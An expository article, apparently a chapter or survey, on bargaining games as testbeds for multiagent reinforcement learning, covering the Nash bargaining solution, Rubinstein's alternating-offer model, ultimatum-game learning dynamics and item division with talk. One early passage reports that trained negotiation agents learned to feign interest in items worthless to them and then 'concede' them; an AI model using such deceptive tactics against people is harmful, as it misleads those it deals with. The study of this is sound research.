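# Bargaining games as testbeds for multiagent reinforcement learning

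## What bargaining games are and why learning agents are tested on them

In a bargaining game, all the players can gain from a deal, but they prefer different deals. Wage talks between an employer and a union have this form, as does trade between two countries. Multiagent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field use small artificial bargaining games to find out when such programs reach agreement, how much value the agreements create, and who gets most of it.

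### Dividing six items

Suppose two players must divide one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Player 2 values the book at 4, the hats at nothing and each ball at 2. All the items together are worth 10 points to each player. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal. If they never agree, each receives a disagreement payoff of zero. The surplus is the amount a deal adds to their combined disagreement payoffs.

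This example follows the rules in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues. A pool holds five to seven items and is worth a total of 10 points to each player. Every item has value for at least one player and some have value for both, so the players cannot both score 10. Each player sees only its own values. Player 1 does not know that the hats are worthless to player 2, so player 2 can pretend to want them and then "concede" them in return for a ball. Lewis and colleagues found that their trained agents did this.

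There are 24 ways to divide the pool, and the two payoffs add up to anything from 4 to 16. A game whose payoffs need not add up to a constant is a general-sum game. Five of the 24 divisions are Pareto-efficient, which means that no other division makes one player better off without making the other worse off:

| Player 1 takes | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
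| Both hats | 6 | 10 | 16 | 60 |
| Both hats, one ball | 7 | 8 | 15 | 56 |
| Both hats, two balls | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| Both hats, three balls | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If player 1 takes the hats and the book, player 1 scores 7 and player 2 scores 6. That deal is inefficient because player 1 could swap the book for a ball, still score 7, and raise player 2's score to 8.

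Efficiency narrows the field to five deals and then has nothing to add. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, singled out one deal by laying down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. No available deal may be better for both players. If the players' positions are interchangeable, their payoffs must be equal. A change in the units of either player's payoffs must leave the deal the same. Finally, if the players would pick a deal from a long list, they must still pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Only one rule meets all four conditions, and it is to choose the deal that maximizes

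(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is a player's payoff from the deal and d its disagreement payoff. This quantity is the Nash product, and the deal that maximizes it is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example it is the first row of the table, with a product of 60.

Nash allowed lotteries between deals, so any average of two available payoff pairs is also available. The proof rescales the payoffs so that the deal with the highest product gives each player 1. No available deal can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and the condition about shorter lists makes it the solution for the original set too.

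The condition about units explains why researchers often report the product of the payoffs as well as the sum. If player 1's points all counted triple, the first row would still have the highest product, but the fourth row, where player 1 takes all the balls, would have the highest sum. The Nash solution need not be an equal split. In Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack also trade small items such as a book and a pen, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. A rule that maximized the smaller of the two payoffs would choose the second row of the table above, where the payoffs are 7 and 8.

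Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. In the item game, agents by design don't fully know each other's preferences, so the Nash product is better for scoring the deals they reach than for predicting them.

### Why equilibrium does not settle the matter

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not the negotiation that leads to it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash added a second approach, which models the negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses its strategy independently. The usual tool for analyzing such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Regret measures how far a player is from equilibrium. It is the payoff the player would have got from its best response to what the others did, minus the payoff it actually got. At a Nash equilibrium,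 every player's regret is zero.

The simplest model of haggling is the simultaneous-demand game, or Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of 100 points at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets its demand; otherwise, both get nothing. If both demand 60, they score zero. Each could have scored 40 by demanding 40 instead, so each has a regret of 40. If they demand 80 and 20, both regrets are zero, because either player would get nothing by demanding more and would lose points by demanding less. The same is true of 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and every other pair of demands that adds up to 100, so every efficient split is an equilibrium.

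Some equilibria are inefficient. If both players demand everything, neither can gain by changing its demand alone, and both score zero. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists others in which the players choose at random, for example between demands of 30 and 70. In that equilibrium, each player demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 otherwise. Each player scores 30 points on average, so an average of 40 of the 100 points are wasted.

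Adding items also multiplies the number of equilibria. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two players simultaneously assign each of several disks to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of its value. Every outcome in which they agree on all the disks is a Nash equilibrium, so a game with k disks has 2ᵏ equilibria, or 64 with six disks.

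Theorists can recover a single prediction by adding assumptions. If the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, the equilibria of the demand game approach the Nash bargaining solution as the uncertainty shrinks. If the players instead take turns making offers and delay leaves them worse off, there is also a unique equilibrium once theorists rule out threats that a player would not carry out. Learning agents start with none of this reasoning, and the equilibrium they reach, if any, depends on how they train.

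### How the agents learn

A reinforcement-learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move given what the agent has seen so far. The policy is usually a neural network. The agent plays the game many times, and training repeatedly adjusts the network to make moves that led to high payoffs more likely. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way to divide items in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. Each agent i maximized E[Rᵢ] + λH(πᵢ), its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in its policy πᵢ, which kept it trying new moves.

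Each agent has its own objective, but its reward depends on both agents' policies, and both keep changing. Demanding all three balls earns a high reward until the partner learns to refuse. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge under these conditions. They also found that agents trained together can overfit to each other, so that they do well with their training partner but badly with a different one.

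Researchers check for this by comparing self-play, in which an agent meets copies from its own training run, with cross-play, in which it meets agents from separate runs. The runs may differ only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the chance events. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a study of simulated driving, agents from five seeds did about equally well in the five self-play pairings and the 20 cross-play pairings. A gap is therefore not inevitable, but negotiating agents have many ways to develop habits that agents from other runs don't share. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that different runs of one method can end with different conventions for making offers. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), an early study, tested contract negotiators on partners they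 had never met in training. These pairs generally reached poor deals. They agreed in 98% of negotiations when both had trained on a prosocial reward, which counts the other player's payoff as well as one's own, and in only 59% when both were selfish.

One remedy is to train against a population of partners. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the same paper, builds the population as it goes:

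1. Give each player one policy, usually one that moves at random.
2. Have the players' policies play each other in every combination, and record the average payoffs in a table. The table is itself a small game, the meta-game, whose strategies are whole policies.
3. Compute from the table a mixture over each player's policies, for example a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
4. Freeze the existing policies. For each player, train one new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, with a fresh draw for each game.
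5. Add the new policies to the population, fill in the missing cells of the table and go back to step 3.

The opponents in step 4 are fixed, so training there is an ordinary single-agent problem. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the estimated regret drops below a threshold. That estimate can be too low, because nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, and a trained one gives only a lower bound on regret (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, 2024).

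The demand game is a good small test of the loop. If both players start with random demands between 0 and 100, a demand of d succeeds with probability 1 − d/100, so the best response is to demand 50. The best response to 50 is also 50, and the loop settles on an equal split. If player 1 instead starts with a fixed demand of 80, player 2 first learns to demand 20. Player 1 can do no better than 80 in response, so the loop settles on 80 and 20. Regret is zero in both cases, and the starting policies alone determine the split.

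Lanctot and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that responses to an equilibrium overfit to it in general-sum games. In their version, every policy in the population keeps some minimum probability in the mixture. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of work with such payoff tables, also cites ample evidence that training against a Nash mixture is not always the best way to find new strategies. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2023), which deals with negotiation, Li, Lanctot and colleagues tried choosing the mixture in step 3 by its Nash product, which steers the population towards deals that are good for both sides.

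### What bargaining games offer as a test

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game against any opponent, and all equilibria are equally good, so distance from equilibrium is an adequate measure of how well an agent plays. In a fully cooperative game, the players share one reward, so the team's total reward is an adequate measure.

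Neither measure is enough for bargaining. In the demand game, a player who demands 80 and a player who demands 50 are each following a strategy from some zero-regret equilibrium, but both get nothing when they play each other. The total payoff ignores how the payoff is divided. In the item game, the hats deal has the highest total but gives player 1 less than any other efficient deal. Li and Wellman responded by treating the training methods themselves as strategies in a larger game.

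Bargaining games make the two questions easy to separate. From the final division, a researcher can count how often agents agree, how many of their deals are Pareto-efficient, and how the points are split. Lewis and colleagues chose negotiation partly because it mixes cooperation with conflict while "success is easy to measure". The rules are short, but the game is too large to solve by listing every situation. Li and colleagues estimate that player 1 in their ten-turn version can face about 13 trillion distinct situations, counting only what that player can see. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses a ten-turn item division to test whether a program can find low-regret strategies from a fixed set of recorded games, without playing new ones.

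Bargaining games also give researchers control, since they can shorten the deadline or penalize delay and leave everything else unchanged. This flexibility limits what any single result can prove. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that varies the number of players, how far their interests align and several other properties. No method the researchers tried was best across all the settings, and they advise comparing methods only under identical rules. They also object that most bargaining benchmarks concern a single final outcome, with offers that bind nobody until the other side accepts, whereas real negotiators often build an agreement out of many small binding commitments.

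The experiments in the following sections vary these features:

- Deadline: how many offers the players can make before they are left with their disagreement payoffs.
- Breakdown risk: the chance in each round that the game ends without a deal.
- Discount factor: the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a deal's value for each round of delay.
- Outside offer: a fallback that a player can take instead of a deal, and whether the other player knows its size.
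- Private values: how much each player knows about what the other wants.
- Talk: whether the players can send messages as well as offers, and whether the messages commit them to anything.
- Repetition: whether the same players meet again and can respond to earlier rounds.
- Training reward: whether an agent learns from its own payoff alone or from the other player's as well.
- Partner: a copy of the agent, a separately trained agent, a person, or a hardliner, which demands nearly everything and never concedes.

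## Dividing a fixed sum: the ultimatum game and alternating offers

In the simultaneous-demand game, every efficient split is an equilibrium, so theory does not determine which one learning agents ought to reach. It does determine this when the players move in turn. The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which player 1 proposes a division of 100 points and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If player 2 rejects it, both get nothing.

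### Solving the game backwards

Every split is still a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 plans to reject any offer below 40, for example, player 1's best response is to offer exactly 40. But player 2 would not want to carry out this threat if player 1 offered 30, because rejecting the offer would mean getting nothing instead of 30 points.

A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, and a subgame perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This rules out player 2's threat. Player 2 accepts any positive offer, so player 1 offers the smallest possible amount and keeps almost all 100 points.

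Adding a second round lets player 2 answer a rejected offer with an offer of its own. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, 100 points in round 2 are worth 90 in round 1. If the game reaches round 2, player 2 makes the final offer and takes all 100 points, so in round 1 it refuses anything below 90. Player 1 therefore offers 90 and keeps 10. In general, the first proposer in a two-round game keeps 1 − δ of the sum and offers δ, as *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) sets out.

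With three rounds, player 1 makes the final offer and would take all 100 points in round 3, which are worth 90 in round 2. Player 2 therefore has to offer 90 in round 2 and would keep 10. Those 10 points are worth 9 in round 1, so player 1 offers 9 and keeps 91.

The same step works for any deadline. If sₙ is the first proposer's share of the sum when n rounds remain, then sₙ = 1 − δsₙ₋₁, starting from s₁ = 1. The table gives player 1's points for three discount factors:

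| Number of rounds | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 91 | 99 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 95.2 |
| No deadline | 66.7 | 52.6 | 50.3 |

When delay reduces the sum's value only slightly, the player who makes the last offer gets most of it. At δ = 0.99, moving the deadline from round 10 to round 11 raises player 1's share from 4.8 points to 95.2. At δ = 0.5 the same change barely matters, because anything the last proposer could take in round 10 is worth very little in round 1. An experiment with patient agents and a deadline therefore tests the theory only if the agents know which round is the last. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining program that averages the deadline solution with the no-deadline one to reduce this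 swing.

### Rubinstein's solution without a deadline

With no last round there is nowhere to start working backwards. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the game anyway, for two players who may differ in patience. Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y be player 2's share when player 2 proposes. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so the proposer has to offer exactly what that is worth:

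1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

These equations assume that a player makes the same demand whenever it proposes. To drop this assumption, let M be the largest share that player 1 gets as proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. When player 2 proposes, player 1 accepts anything above δ₁M, since it cannot get more by waiting. Player 2 can therefore secure 1 − δ₁M as proposer, and as responder it refuses anything below δ₂(1 − δ₁M). So M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M), which rearranges to M ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same argument applied to player 1's smallest share shows that it cannot be lower than this value. The equilibrium division is therefore unique, and the players agree on it in the first round. Any delay among trained agents who know each other's discount factors departs from this prediction.

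If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 52.6 points. If player 2's factor falls to 0.8, player 1 gets 71.4. If player 1's factor is 0.8 and player 2's is 0.9, player 1 gets 35.7. If player 2 has no patience (δ₂ = 0), it accepts anything, as in the ultimatum game. If player 1 has no patience, the split is the same as in the two-round game. When both players are very patient, only their relative impatience matters. With factors of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.98 for player 2, player 2 loses twice as much per round and gets about half as much, 33 points to player 1's 67.

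The form of the delay cost also affects how the sum is divided. Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed amount for every round of delay. If player 1's cost is even slightly lower than player 2's, player 1 gets the whole sum.

When the players have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), which is always more than half. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, points out that training cannot remove this advantage, because it comes from the rules. Experimenters can shrink it by shortening the time between offers. *On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015) proposes letting the players bid for the right to go first, so that the outcome no longer depends on who goes first.

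### Two kinds of fallback

So far, a player who reaches no deal has received nothing. Suppose instead that player 2 has a fallback worth b, player 1 has none, and both are very patient. The effect of b depends on how player 2 comes to receive it.

Player 2 might have an outside offer that it can take instead of continuing to bargain. Without one, player 2 would get about 0.5 of the sum. An outside offer of 0.3 doesn't change this, because player 1 knows that player 2 would rather keep bargaining for 0.5 than leave with 0.3. If the outside offer is 0.6, player 2 would leave unless player 1 matched it, so player 1 offers exactly 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

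Alternatively, the fallback might be what player 2 receives if the talks break down by accident. After each rejection the game ends with a small probability p, player 2 gets b and player 1 gets nothing. There is no other cost of delay. The two equations become

1 − x = pb + (1 − p)y and 1 − y = (1 − p)x,

and their solution is x = (1 − b)/(2 − p). As p approaches zero, player 1's share approaches (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.3 the split is 0.35 to 0.65, and with b = 0.6 it is 0.2 to 0.8. Neither player chooses a breakdown, so player 2 does not have to make a believable threat. Every rejection simply exposes player 1 to a worse loss than player 2.

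| Player 2's fallback | Split if it is an outside offer | Split if it follows a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.80 |

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models of bargaining. Players settle out of impatience in one and out of fear of a breakdown in the other. In both, the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided that the analyst uses the right disagreement payoffs. With a risk of breakdown, these payoffs are 0 and b, and the split in the right-hand column maximizes x(1 − x − b). With an outside offer, both are 0, because the players would get nothing from arguing forever, and the offer only sets a minimum for player 2's share.

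In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), which tested people, this prediction performed well against the older practice of treating outside offers as disagreement payoffs. Designers of learning environments face the same choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that they have to specify each agent's fallback but usually leave it implicit. If all fallbacks are zero, the difference disappears, because a breakdown risk of p then has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − p.

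### Why responders hardly learn to accept small offers

People do not play the ultimatum game as subgame perfection predicts. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that most human proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. Simulations have cast doubt on the natural guess that people play this way because they care about fairness and that a program that cares only about its payoff would end up at the subgame perfect split.

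Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated two large populations, proposers and responders, who meet at random to divide 40 units. Each proposer makes a fixed offer from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum that it will accept. The subgame perfect offer is 1. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation,

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where xᵢ is the fraction of proposers who offer i, πᵢ is their average payoff and π̄ is the average payoff of all proposers. A strategy that earns more than average becomes more common. A similar equation governs the responders. Although biologists devised the equation, Gale and colleagues also derived it from a simple model of individual learning.

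When every strategy was equally common at the start, the proposers settled on an offer of 9, or 22.5% of the sum, because they got stronger feedback than the responders. Once nearly everyone offers 9, a responder who insists on 9 earns almost the same as one who would accept anything. If one proposer in a thousand still offers 4, the responder who insists on 9 loses an average of 0.004 units per game. A proposer's choice has a much larger effect on its payoff. An offer of 9 leaves the proposer 31 units, while an offer of 8 leaves 32 if the responder accepts, so 9 is the better offer as soon as more than one responder in 32 refuses 8. Low offers therefore disappear before responders have learned to accept them, and responders then get almost no feedback that would teach them to.

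*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) makes the imbalance explicit in a smaller game, where the proposer offers the responder either half of $10 or only $2. Both players repeatedly adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own payoff. The responder always has some incentive to accept the $2 more often, but its strength is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of an even split, so it weakens as even splits become more common. The proposer shifts towards the even split whenever the responder accepts the low offer less than 5/8 of the time.

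### Noise and reputation

One could object that these threats survive only because nobody tests them. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise: in each population, a constant fraction of agents misread the game and adopt a strategy at random. Some proposers then always make low offers, and responders who refuse them always pay for it. The table shows the offer on which the proposers settled, out of 40:

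| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The absolute amount of noise matters much less than which population is noisier. Responders learn to accept low offers when proposers are noisy, but noise among responders means that some of them keep refusing such offers. The subgame perfect offer of 1 appears only when proposers are at least a hundred times as noisy as responders.

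Gale and colleagues argued that responders should be the noisier population, because agents take less care when little is at stake, and a responder facing tiny offers has little to lose. When they let the noise depend on the stakes, they got an offer of 9 in all 16 settings they tried, with responders two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers. They warned against attaching importance to the number 9, which depends on how the mistakes are distributed. The outcome also depends on the starting point. If all the responders begin with a minimum of 3 and the proposers with high offers, the offers fall to 3 and stay there.

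Nowak and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar model. Each of 100 players acts in both roles, offering p as proposer and accepting no less than q as responder. Players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherit p and q with changes of up to 0.005. Both values fell close to zero, and Nowak and colleagues concluded that any evolutionary mechanism, including learning by trial and error, leads to low offers. That conclusion is too strong, given the earlier simulations. The results probably differ because the models include different kinds of mistake. Gale's misreading responders can adopt any minimum, so new responders who reject low offers keep appearing. Small mutations let the whole population drift towards low minimums while offers are still high, after which low offers earn more.

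Nowak and colleagues then gave proposers information about past deals. Each accepted deal becomes known to a fraction w of the players, and a proposer who knows that a responder once accepted less than p offers only that smaller amount. Accepting a low offer therefore leads to more low offers. As w rose, offers and minimums both climbed towards one half, even though the same two players never had to meet twice.

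### Agents that play each other repeatedly

Reinforcement-learning experiments usually do have the same two agents meet again and again. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, studied a pair of Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future payoff from taking action a in situation s. After every round it moves the relevant entry a fraction α of the way towards

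π + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where π is the payoff it just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the weight on future rounds. This γ differs from Rubinstein's discount factor. It does not shrink the sum during a negotiation, but determines how much an agent cares about later negotiations.

The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chose one of the same three shares as the minimum it would accept. The situation s was the pair of choices in the previous round. The agents alternated roles and picked a random action 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and measured behavior after 100 million rounds.

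Subgame perfection predicts an offer of 0.3, the lowest available. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agents settled on the even split in roughly 80% to 85% of cases and on 0.3 in nearly all the others, so a responder averaged about 0.47 per round. When γ was reduced to 0.1, they settled only on the low split. The result also depended on the size of the low offer. Nearly all pairs ended at the even split when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half did when it was 0.45.

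In the records of play, combinations that fail to produce a deal disappear within about 60,000 rounds. A responder in a pair that has settled on 0.3 then occasionally raises its minimum to 0.5. Some proposers raise their offer to match, and the pair stays at the even split, but others do not, and the responder goes back to 0.3. Once both agents have firm preferences, exploration rarely changes them.

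Information about the responder influences offers here too, as reputation did in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues. Each agent sees the minimum that the responder set in the previous round, even if the offer was well above it. When a responder lowered its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3, the proposer tended to lower its offer soon afterwards. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with fixed roles, with random roles, and with 50 agents who each played two neighbors. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that Q-learners on a two-dimensional grid also reach fairer splits than agents who imitate successful neighbors.

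*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used the same three offers and learning parameters with fixed roles, and gave agents an extra reward whenever both got the same amount. As the weight on that reward grew, the share of even offers rose from about 85% to nearly 100%. At a middling weight, most responders lowered their minimum to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues call this forgiveness, but the feedback argument also explains it. If the proposer would offer 0.5 anyway, the responder has no reason to insist on it, and a lower minimum also lets the responder get something from the occasional random low offer.

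### Learners with full information about their mistakes

The learners in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) get much more feedback than a Q-learner, which sees only the payoff of the action it took. After each round, a "firm" that makes offers and a "worker" that sets the minimum it will accept both learn what each of their possible actions would have earned. Each then updates its strategy with Follow the Regularized Leader, an algorithm that favors actions with high payoffs but penalizes distance from a reference strategy. With a suitable learning rate, the algorithm's average regret goes to zero against any opponent.

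Kamp and colleagues proved that when the reference point is zero, two such learners always approach a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game. The proof tracks the highest minimum that the worker still uses with positive probability, which is k steps on a grid that divides the sum into D steps. The firm does better by offering k steps than k − 1 if the worker uses that minimum with a probability above 1/(D − k + 1), which is the 1 in 32 worked out above for 9 units out of 40. If the probability stays high enough for long enough, the firm settles on k. If it drops too low, the firm cuts its offer, the worker gives up that minimum, and the process repeats one step down. The highest minimum never goes back up, so the process must end.

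Kamp and colleagues tried grids of 10 to 50 steps, several learning rates and reference points, and every pair of fixed starting strategies. The worker's final payoff ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 of the sum, although the predicted payoff was zero. With a 30-step grid, a learning rate of 0.5 and reference points of zero, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. All runs converged within 8,000 learning steps, and at the end neither player could gain more than 0.0000001 by changing its strategy.

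Since the starting strategies determine the result, Kamp and colleagues also asked which ones self-interested players would choose. They model this choice as a meta-game whose payoffs are the final shares. In the example above, the meta-game's solution gives the firm 0.8 and the worker 0.2. The firm benefits from proposing but cannot force the worker down to the worst outcome.

They then added a second round with a counteroffer, using a discount factor of 0.1, 0.55 or 0.9. The worker's best result fell with the discount factor, as backward induction predicts. But the final split again depended on the starting strategies, and the learners had learned to make threats. Some workers would refuse a low offer, which was a credible threat because their counteroffer was worth more. Some firms would refuse a small but positive counteroffer in the last round, even though refusing left them with nothing,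 so their threat was not credible. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) had earlier given conditions under which a learning algorithm settles on an unequal equilibrium in bargaining games with any finite number of rounds.

### Agents that come closer to the prediction

Some reinforcement learners do reach the subgame perfect split. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) paired a proposer that was a bandit algorithm, which learns the average payoff of each action and ignores context, with a neural network responder trained by reinforcement learning. The proposer learned to keep most of $10, and the responder learned to accept any split. With a different responder, trained to reject unfair splits, the proposer moved to about 50:50.

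Deep reinforcement learning agents can also learn to respond to time pressure, at least against a fixed opponent. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent had to decide when to accept offers from an opponent that conceded steadily over 20 rounds. Without discounting, the best policy was to wait until the last moment, although an agent that missed the deadline received −1. The agent accepted earlier when discounting was heavier or the opponent conceded faster.

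When both sides adapt, patience seems to matter less than Rubinstein's formula implies. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) analyzes tens of thousands of alternating-offer games from a competition between agents that bargain in language. Of the 19,454 opponents that both accepted and rejected offers, 93.1% behaved as if they had a single minimum acceptable offer. More patient opponents held out for more, but the increase was far less steep than the formula predicts. Opponents also strongly favored even splits. In games where the discount factors were private and the deadline unknown, they accepted 83% of first offers of exactly half, but only 61% of first offers of 48%. The two offers came from different versions of the agent, which did not face identical sets of opponents, so part of the gap may have another cause.

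Language models are also flawed tests of the theory because their training data includes descriptions of the ultimatum game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, around the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which models with stronger reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution than to human results.

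### Failure to learn, or a different equilibrium?

When learned play differs from the subgame perfect split, the agents may not have finished learning, in which case longer training or more varied experience would bring them to that split. Or they may have converged to an equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes.

Some results are consistent with learning that has not finished. In the simulations by Gale and colleagues with noise of 0.01 among proposers and 0.0001 among responders, offers first steadied at 9 and only much later fell to 1. An experimenter who stopped at the first plateau would have wrongly reported 9 as the final offer. Responders also learned to accept small offers when they received enough of them, as the noise table shows. In reinforcement learning, those offers come from the proposer's exploration, so a result obtained with little exploration may change with more.

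But more training would not have changed what the learners of Kamp and colleagues did, because they had the payoff of every alternative and none was higher. In their one-round game, the worker also commits to a minimum before seeing the offer, as do the responders of Zheng and colleagues. Such a responder never has to decide whether to accept a low offer it has already seen, so there is no empty threat for subgame perfection to rule out. The two-round game is stronger evidence because the firms would actually face the counteroffer they planned to refuse, and some still planned to refuse it after training.

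The Q-learners play a repeated game, in which refusing a low offer can lead to better offers later, so the one-round prediction is the wrong benchmark for them. Suppose roles are fixed and the responder is offered 0.3. The proposer will offer 0.3 forever if the responder accepts, but 0.5 forever if it refuses. Accepting is worth 0.3/(1 − γ) to the responder and refusing is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if γ is above 0.6. Consistent with this, low offers prevailed at γ = 0.1 and even splits at γ = 0.9. Zheng and colleagues found the two about equally common at γ = 0.6 with α = 0.12, though the match with the calculated threshold may be partly luck, since their agents alternated roles and α also affected the result.

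This reading has some theoretical support. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that Q-learners with finite memory can learn subgame perfect equilibria of a repeated game with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that any deviation would lower the payoff of the player who made it. An even split can meet this condition if proposers punish a responder for lowering its minimum. The proof also allows other results, and the Q-learning pairs that stayed at 0.3 had found another stable one.

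The even split between Q-learners is therefore best explained as an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the unequal splits that Kamp and colleagues found as equilibria that depend on the starting point. Unfinished learning remains a serious possibility when agents rarely see low offers and the experimenter has tried only one training length. Measuring regret on the offers that agents actually make cannot show whether learning has finished, because a responder that would refuse 4 units loses nothing until someone offers 4. The direct test is to present the trained responder with every possible offer, then resume training with a proposer forced to keep making the low ones.

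## Dividing items with a channel for talk: selfish and prosocial learners

In the ultimatum game and its extensions, each player knows what every division is worth to the other. When players don't know this, talking could help them find the efficient deals if both told the truth, but each also has a reason to lie. Cao and colleagues use a game to test whether learning agents invent a useful language in this situation, and whether that depends on their rewards.

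### The rules

Each game starts with a pool of three types of item, with zero to five items of each type. Each player has a private value per item for each type, drawn at random from 0 to 10. The players take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new proposal for how many items of each type they want. When a player accepts, the proposer gets what it asked for and the other player gets the rest. If nobody accepts before the turn limit, both score zero. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, and the players don't know it, so neither can count on the advantage of making the last proposal.

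The players have two channels, of which Cao and colleagues opened one, both or neither. The proposal channel shows each player the other's proposals. The message channel carries a string of six symbols, which have no meaning at the start of training and do not bind the sender. When the proposal channel is closed, the players still make binding proposals, but each has to accept or refuse the other's proposal without seeing it.

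Cao and colleagues also varied the reward, which was either selfish or prosocial. The prosocial reward was the combined value that both players got.

### What the agents achieved

The table shows each pair's combined value as a fraction of the maximum, which a pair reaches when every item goes to the player who values it more. Cao and colleagues averaged the results over 20 training runs, with 128 games per run.

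| Reward | Proposals only | Messages only | Both channels | Neither channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Two baselines help interpret these scores. An item is worth 5 points on average to a given player and 6.8 points on average to whichever player values it more, so if one player takes everything, the pair gets about 73% of the available value. If one player chooses the division knowing only its own values, the pair does best when that player keeps the items it values above 5 and gives away the rest. That yields 6.4 points per item, or about 93%. Scores well above 93% require the players to share information somehow.

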